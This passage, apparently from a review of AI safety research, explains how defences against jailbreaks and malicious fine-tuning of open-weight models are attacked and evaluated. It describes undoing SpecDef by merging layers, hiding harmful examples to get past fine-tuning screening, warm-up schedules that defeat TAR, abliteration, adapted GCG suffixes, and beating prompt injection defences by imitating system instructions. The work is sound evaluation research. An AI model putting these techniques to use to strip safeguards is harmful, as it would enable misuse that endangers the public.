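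The same study raised the score of a heavily filtered *Deep Ignorance* model from 40.8% to 61.8% in about 126 steps at a still higher learning rate, although such models had resisted 10,000 steps in the original tests. The two results aren't directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that models could guess from the options, and the filtered model's higher starting score here suggests that Rosati and colleagues kept them.

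SpecDef has serious drawbacks even when an attacker doesn't try to undo it. It also blocks harmless fine-tuning, one of the main reasons people download open models. If its multiplier, α, is too small, it can speed up harmful fine-tuning. At the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning took 293 steps on the ordinary model but an average of 33 with α at 1,000, although at least one of the three runs at that setting broke down.

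SpecDef also does nothing against jailbreak prompts. It is designed to leave the model's output essentially unchanged, so a jailbreak that worked before should still work. Among the defences covered so far, it is the clearest example of one that resists fine-tuning but gives no reason to expect any protection against black-box attacks.

### The limit on slowing training

An attacker who recognises SpecDef can merge each altered layer with the one that cancels it, just as multiplying 3,000 by 0.001 gives back the original 3. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this, and their main negative result also covers versions that hide the change better. Let *M* be the largest singular value in any of the model's *n* weight matrices. By inserting at most (*k* − 1)*n* extra layers, an attacker can reduce it to

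$$M^{1/k}$$

without changing the model's output. The attacker splits one huge stretch into several moderate ones. For example, three layers that each stretch by 100 can replace one that stretches by 1,000,000. To make the attacker add one more layer per matrix, the developer has to multiply the stretch by another large factor, while the attacker's costs rise only in proportion to the number of layers.

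On a 360-million-parameter model with every layer altered, undoing an α of 100,000 made the model about four times larger, and undoing an α of 10 million made it about ten times larger. In one of these attacks, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. With a large model, such increases would deter a casual user but not a government.

The proof covers networks that alternate matrix multiplications with functions that don't greatly amplify their inputs, and it extends to transformers under further technical conditions. A companion theorem shows that, if the training data are also bounded in size, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, which is where the attack works.

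Rosati and colleagues conclude that any defence that works by slowing convergence is vulnerable to this attack. This broader conclusion also depends on ruling out other ways to slow training, such as trapping the attacker's training at a bad solution or starting it far from a good one. They rule these out using earlier research, not a new proof. The theorem also gives a level of resources at which the attack succeeds, but this may not be the minimum needed.

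Defences may still work if they make the attacker need something other than more training steps. When knowledge is missing from the weights, the attacker has to find the data, however fast the model learns. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), from Apple, describes a defence that raises the memory needed for fine-tuning, and reports success against attackers who know exactly how the defence works. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at hardware that checks what software it runs, and at forms of encryption, though these would restrict what people can do with a downloaded model.

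### Fine-tuning services

A company that sells fine-tuning falls between the two extremes. It can screen what customers upload, limit the number of fine-tuning jobs, filter the fine-tuned model's answers and require a safer training objective, such as the one Qi and colleagues proposed.

Murphy and colleagues needed few resources to defeat the screening on commercial models from 2024 and 2025. They typically hid 100 harmful examples among several thousand harmless ones. A job took 1.5 to 4 hours and cost $50 on average. For GPT-4.1, they needed ten minutes of engineering and less than an hour in total.

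Fine-tuning attacks produced much more harmful responses than prompting alone. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, several strong prompt attacks scored below 0.6 on every model, while fine-tuning with the most effective kind of jailbreak in the training data scored 0.8 or more. These jailbreaks pit the model's tendency to be helpful against its safety training. General knowledge stayed about the same after fine-tuning on three of the four OpenAI models tested.

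The correlation between a jailbreak's strength as a prompt and its strength in training held even when the researchers left out jailbreaks that had failed completely as prompts. But weak prompts can still do harm in training. When Murphy and colleagues added plain style instructions, such as a request for a formal tone, to the harmful examples, GPT-4o's harmfulness after fine-tuning rose from about 0.35 to 0.7 or more, even though these instructions aren't jailbreaks. Meaningless trigger phrases also made several models more harmful. A company that screened uploads only for known jailbreaks would miss both the style instructions and the trigger phrases.

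### Testing the worst case before release

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version of gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released its weights in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

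Removing the refusals was the easy part of the attack. Rewarding the model for complying cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% without reducing its general ability. On one test that required long answers about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused every question. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20%.

OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology-related datasets before pretraining gpt-oss. This had no visible effect, as gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

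Wallace and colleagues then trained the model further on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking challenges. For the biology comparison, they used a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about as well on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. Neither model solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

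The comparison therefore didn't count either model's refusal training in its favour. The case for releasing gpt-oss rested on what the model could do once its defences had failed, and on what people could already get elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues found that releasing it added little to the risk from existing open models. They probably underestimated what those models could do, because they didn't maliciously fine-tune them too. They also warned that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a serious danger.

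### Served, released and stolen models

How much a weight-level defence adds depends on what else stands in the attacker's way:

| How the attacker reaches the model | Other obstacles | What a defence in the weights adds |
|---|---|---|
| Through the company's interface | Filters, query limits, bans, updates | A further barrier to jailbreaks |
| By downloading open weights | None the developer controls | A delay, or missing knowledge that the attacker must supply |
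| By stealing the weights | Security before the theft, none afterwards | The same as for open weights, against a probably more capable attacker |

Recent tests show how much the first two rows can differ. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Because a protected Claude may have filters as well as safety training, the result compares two ways of releasing a model more than two defences in the weights.

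Keeping the weights private also protects a capability only until an open model catches up. By the method of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the best open model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For hacking ability, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. The UK AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months for earlier open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

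An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may therefore only have to wait until similar abilities become widely available. A delay of months can still be valuable. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that those organisations found more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities widely available.

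Open release also spares most attackers the cost of an attack, because once one skilled person has removed a defence and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it. If 1,000 people shared the $5,000 cost of breaking model B in the earlier example, each would pay $5, the same as one person attacking model A alone. Developers of open models therefore have to plan for the most capable attacker who is willing to share.

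A thief may prefer to keep a stolen model secret, so fewer people could misuse it. But anyone able to steal a leading company's weights probably has the money and skill to fine-tune them. A company could add a lock like SpecDef to the copies it serves and keep an unlocked copy for its own training, although this would help only if the thief took a locked copy and didn't know how to undo the lock. Knowledge that was never in the weights is harder to steal, but a company may want its best model to have that knowledge for legitimate customers.

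## How should a claim of protection against both be tested?

In a sound test, the evaluator attacks one fixed copy of the defended model with prompts, activation edits and fine-tuning. The evaluator adapts these attacks to the defence, searches for their most effective settings, and includes some attacks that the developer didn't train against. The evaluator also measures how useful the model is before and after the attacks. Researchers have at times left out each of these steps, which made the defence look better than it was.

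The claim also needs limits, because no defence can withstand unlimited retraining. Qi and colleagues, in their study of the durability of safeguards, give the example of the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a model would state the kinds of attack, the training data and the computing time that the defence withstood.

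### One copy of the model, every kind of attack

If an evaluator tests prompts on one version of a model and fine-tuning on another, the combined results may describe a model that doesn't exist. TAR, which rehearses fine-tuning attacks during training, shows how this could happen. Its developers released a biology model, removed contaminated training data, and released a second version. Qi and colleagues tested both:

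| | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, usual format | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |
| School maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Garbling of answers to harmless biology questions (perplexity) | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

The first model scored no better than guessing on WMDP-Bio in the usual format, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. It scored above 45% when the researchers put the questions in Llama's normal chat format and read the full answers. The second model didn't have this weakness, but it often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Combining the second model's resistance to rewording with the first model's more fluent answers about biology would overstate what either model could do.

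Both versions also answered more harmful requests than the original Llama, which a test limited to biology would not have shown. The researchers suggest the new training may have undone some of the model's refusal training.

More often, evaluators leave out a whole kind of attack. SEAM's developers tested it only against fine-tuning, for instance, and Kuo and colleagues later largely defeated it with abliteration. Tampering results can help an evaluator anticipate prompt attacks, but they can't replace prompt tests.

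### Attacks built for the defence

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tried to train models never to write the word "purple". A judge cannot misapply this rule, so any failure must come from the defence. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models on questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make. All three then avoided it on every plain test question, but GCG suffixes made them write it almost every time.

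The researchers next trained the models on ten of these suffixes and tested them on ten new ones. Finally, they reran GCG against the newly trained models.

| Share of answers without "purple" | Before suffix training, GCG suffixes | After suffix training, new ordinary suffixes | After suffix training, suffixes made for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 1.1% | 100% | 8.7% |
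| Vicuna | 3.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-chat | 0.0% | 100% | 7.7% |

The researchers had optimised the suffixes behind the 100% scores against the models as they were before the extra training, though none of those suffixes appeared in that training. The defence did make a fresh attack take more computation. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the suffix grew from 100 to 300 tokens and the search from 500 to 2,300 steps. The attack on Llama-2-chat failed until the researchers removed the model's chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, during the search.

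Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in published defences. They attacked twelve and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the twelve change the model's weights. One is circuit breaking, which their trained attacker defeated on every request. The other two, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, protect against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model reads for a user. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while an adapted search succeeded 96%. The trained attacker beat StruQ in every case they tried, mostly by imitating system-level instructions.

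Even an adapted algorithm can miss weaknesses that people find. On a subset of these tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend telling human testers how the defence works and asking developers to spend time trying to break it by hand. They also checked successful attacks themselves, because an attack can cause an automated judge to record a success without breaking the defence.

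Fine-tuning attacks need adapting too. When Qi and colleagues examined failed attacks on TAR, they found enormous gradients in the first few steps. They suspected that these caused huge updates that wrecked the model before it could relearn any biology. An attacker can avoid this by starting with a low learning rate. With a warm-up of *w* steps, the learning rate at step *t* is

$$\eta_t = \eta\,\frac{t}{w} \qquad \text{for } t \le w$$

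One of the original attacks had a 30-step warm-up, so its first step used about 3% of the full learning rate. The researchers lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps, which cut the first step's rate to 1% of the full rate, and gradually lowered the rate after the warm-up. The original attack sometimes failed, but the new one consistently recovered most of the biology score with almost the same amount of compute. Much as with gradient masking, TAR had made one search method fail but left the knowledge recoverable.

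### Searching the settings

Sometimes an attacker can break a defence just by repeating the attack. The original code for testing RepNoise, which pushes the activations for harmful text towards noise, presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

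They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR. Its developers had reported that two of these failed completely and the third brought WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in five independent runs, but an evaluator who runs it once will probably record a failure.

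An average across many attacks can hide the few that succeed. Tamirisa and colleagues called TAR the first method to prove robust under the tests they considered. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, the main result averaged 28 attacks, 20 of which fine-tuned on the same biology data with different settings. Only two used LoRA, although both teams found that LoRA got past the defence. Suppose 26 attacks left a model scoring 30% and two raised its score to 60%. The average would be about 32%, but an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

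*TamperBench* includes a search for the most harmful attack settings in its test. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models in nine ways and ran 40 trials for nearly every pair of model and attack, varying settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps. They kept the most harmful result that left general ability largely intact. Jailbreak-tuning, which puts jailbreak prompts into the harmful training examples, was typically the most harmful attack. The embedding attack looked comparatively mild on the larger models, but the results may understate its harm. The researchers did not search its settings because each run needed seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run.

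The same study also shows that the choice of attack settings can change which defence looks best. In earlier abstracts, Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as a leading defence, and the version on the ICLR site describes it as often the most robust. Triplet extends circuit breaking by pulling the representations of harmful requests close together, so the model can't answer them in detail. Its average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.25 lower than the undefended model's 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1. But its worst result was only 0.01 below the undefended model's 0.88, so even then Triplet offered almost no protection against an attacker who chose the most effective method.

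In the later version, Hossain and colleagues conclude that the defences largely fail. Triplet, now called CRL, averages 0.70 by one judge, against 0.76 for the undefended model. They also made the attacks much stronger between the two versions. Jailbreak-tuning originally used training data with 2% harmful examples hidden among harmless ones, as an attacker would to get past a company's screening. The later attack uses only harmful examples, since someone with the weights has no screening to evade. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning went from 64 examples to 1,350, and the search now includes runs of up to 1,024 steps. They changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much each mattered, and differences in scoring may also have contributed.

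Triplet was designed to resist prompts and embedding attacks, so it is less surprising that it lost its lead. When the researchers checked their own version of it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut GCG's success rate from 15% to 5%. A defence can therefore work against some prompts and still do little against a well-chosen fine-tuning attack.

The results of prompt tests can also depend on settings such as the system prompt. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) took jailbreaks optimised without a special system prompt and reused them unchanged after giving the model one of five personalities. The test covered seven models and three attacks, and in 18 of the 21 combinations at least one personality made the attack more successful. On Llama-2-7B, telling the model to be conscientious raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. In other cases the change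 helped the defence, and one personality lowered another attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%.

The personalities had nothing to do with safety, and without a jailbreak the models refused every harmful request under all of them. Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. One attack on Llama-2-13B normally succeeded 14% of the time, but giving the model the role of philosophy tutor raised that rate by 50 percentage points, and the role of performance engineer lowered it by 10. No personality was consistently safe or dangerous across models and attacks, so an evaluator can't pick one standard system prompt as the worst case.

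The study proposes a measure of stability, 1 − 2*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the success rates. For Llama-2-7B, the six rates were 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44%. Their standard deviation is 20 points, so the score is 0.6. Vicuna scores much higher, at 0.977, because the same attack nearly always succeeds on it. The measure shows whether a single test is representative, but the highest success rate is a better measure of the risk.

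### Usefulness before and after

T-Vaccine, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, shows why an evaluator should measure a model's usefulness before any attack. Its developers measured how well defended models performed after customers fine-tuned them for a task. Hossain and colleagues applied T-Vaccine themselves and tested the models before any such training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models' score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from about 40% to 8%. The models often copied an example from the prompt or stopped before answering, so they would be nearly useless to anyone who downloaded them and used them without fine-tuning.

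Measuring usefulness after the attack prevents the opposite mistake of counting a broken model as a dangerous one. When the researchers looked only for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning cut the MMLU-Pro accuracy of a model defended with ReFAT from 40% to zero. The model agreed to harmful requests but could probably give little help with them. The researchers' 10% limit on lost accuracy excludes such results.

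A model can also appear to resist attacks because it is less capable. After malicious attacks, the 0.6-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Both refused about equally often, so the smaller model was less harmful mainly because its answers were worse.

The usefulness test also needs enough questions. Hossain and colleagues used 140 to save compute. At an accuracy of 40%, a score from 140 questions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so chance could decide whether an attack near the 10% limit counts.

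### Attacks kept out of training

An evaluator should hold out whole kinds of attack from training, as well as individual examples. The "purple" experiment held out ten suffixes, but they came from the same method and targeted the same earlier model as the ten used in training. The test could therefore show whether the defence had memorised particular strings, but not whether it would resist a different attack.

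RepNoise's developers tested it by fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers, the kind of data it was designed to resist. Qi and colleagues instead fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, and it largely went back to answering harmful questions. They also trained a TAR-protected model only on biology text that TAR was meant to preserve, with none of the forbidden material, and the model regained most of its hazardous biology score.

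Once developers tune their defences against a published attack, it is no longer held out, and a good result against it doesn't show how those defences would handle a new attack. Nasr and colleagues therefore warn against treating their own attacks as a target. They regard surviving a strong test as necessary but not sufficient for a claim of protection, since a different attack might still break the defence.

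### A worked example

In this invented example, an evaluator tests one copy of a defended model, and the undefended original, on 200 harmful requests that the developer never used.

| Attack (invented success rates) | Used in the defence's training? | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Yes | 12% | 0% |
| Prefilling | Yes | 80% | 4% |
| Persistent jailbreak, default system prompt | No | 60% | 9% |
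| Persistent jailbreak, worst of 20 system prompts | No | 72% | 21% |
| GCG adapted to the defence | No | 65% | 26% |
| Abliteration, best layer | No | 95% | 45% |
| Fine-tuning, developer's settings | Yes | 90% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning, best of 40 settings | No | 97% | 88% |

The defence lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68% to 66%, and the strongest fine-tuning attack lowers it further, to 64%. The defended model refuses 11% of harmless requests, up from 3%.

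| Claim | Do the numbers support it? |
|---|---|
| The defence weakens the prompt attacks tested | Yes. The best rate falls from 80% to 26%. |
| Some protection carries over to attacks absent from training | Yes. Persistent jailbreaks, adapted GCG and abliteration all succeed less often. |
| The model never answers a plain harmful request | No. With no successes in 200 requests, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. |
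| Prompts succeed at most 26% of the time | No. Someone may find a better prompt attack. |
| The model resists fine-tuning | Only with the developer's settings. A search raises the success rate from 8% to 88%. |
| The defence protects equally against prompts and tampering | No. The best rates are 26% and 88%. |
| The defence has removed dangerous knowledge | No. The test measured compliance, not whether the knowledge remains in the weights. |
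| The defence costs almost nothing | No. It makes the model refuse nearly four times as many harmless requests. |

A developer who tested only the attacks used in training would see rates of 0%, 4% and 8%, and might claim the model was about equally safe against prompts and fine-tuning. The full table supports using the defence behind a chat interface if the developer can accept the extra refusals. It gives little support for releasing the weights, because an attacker who searches the settings gets a model that answers 88% of harmful requests and is almost as capable as before.
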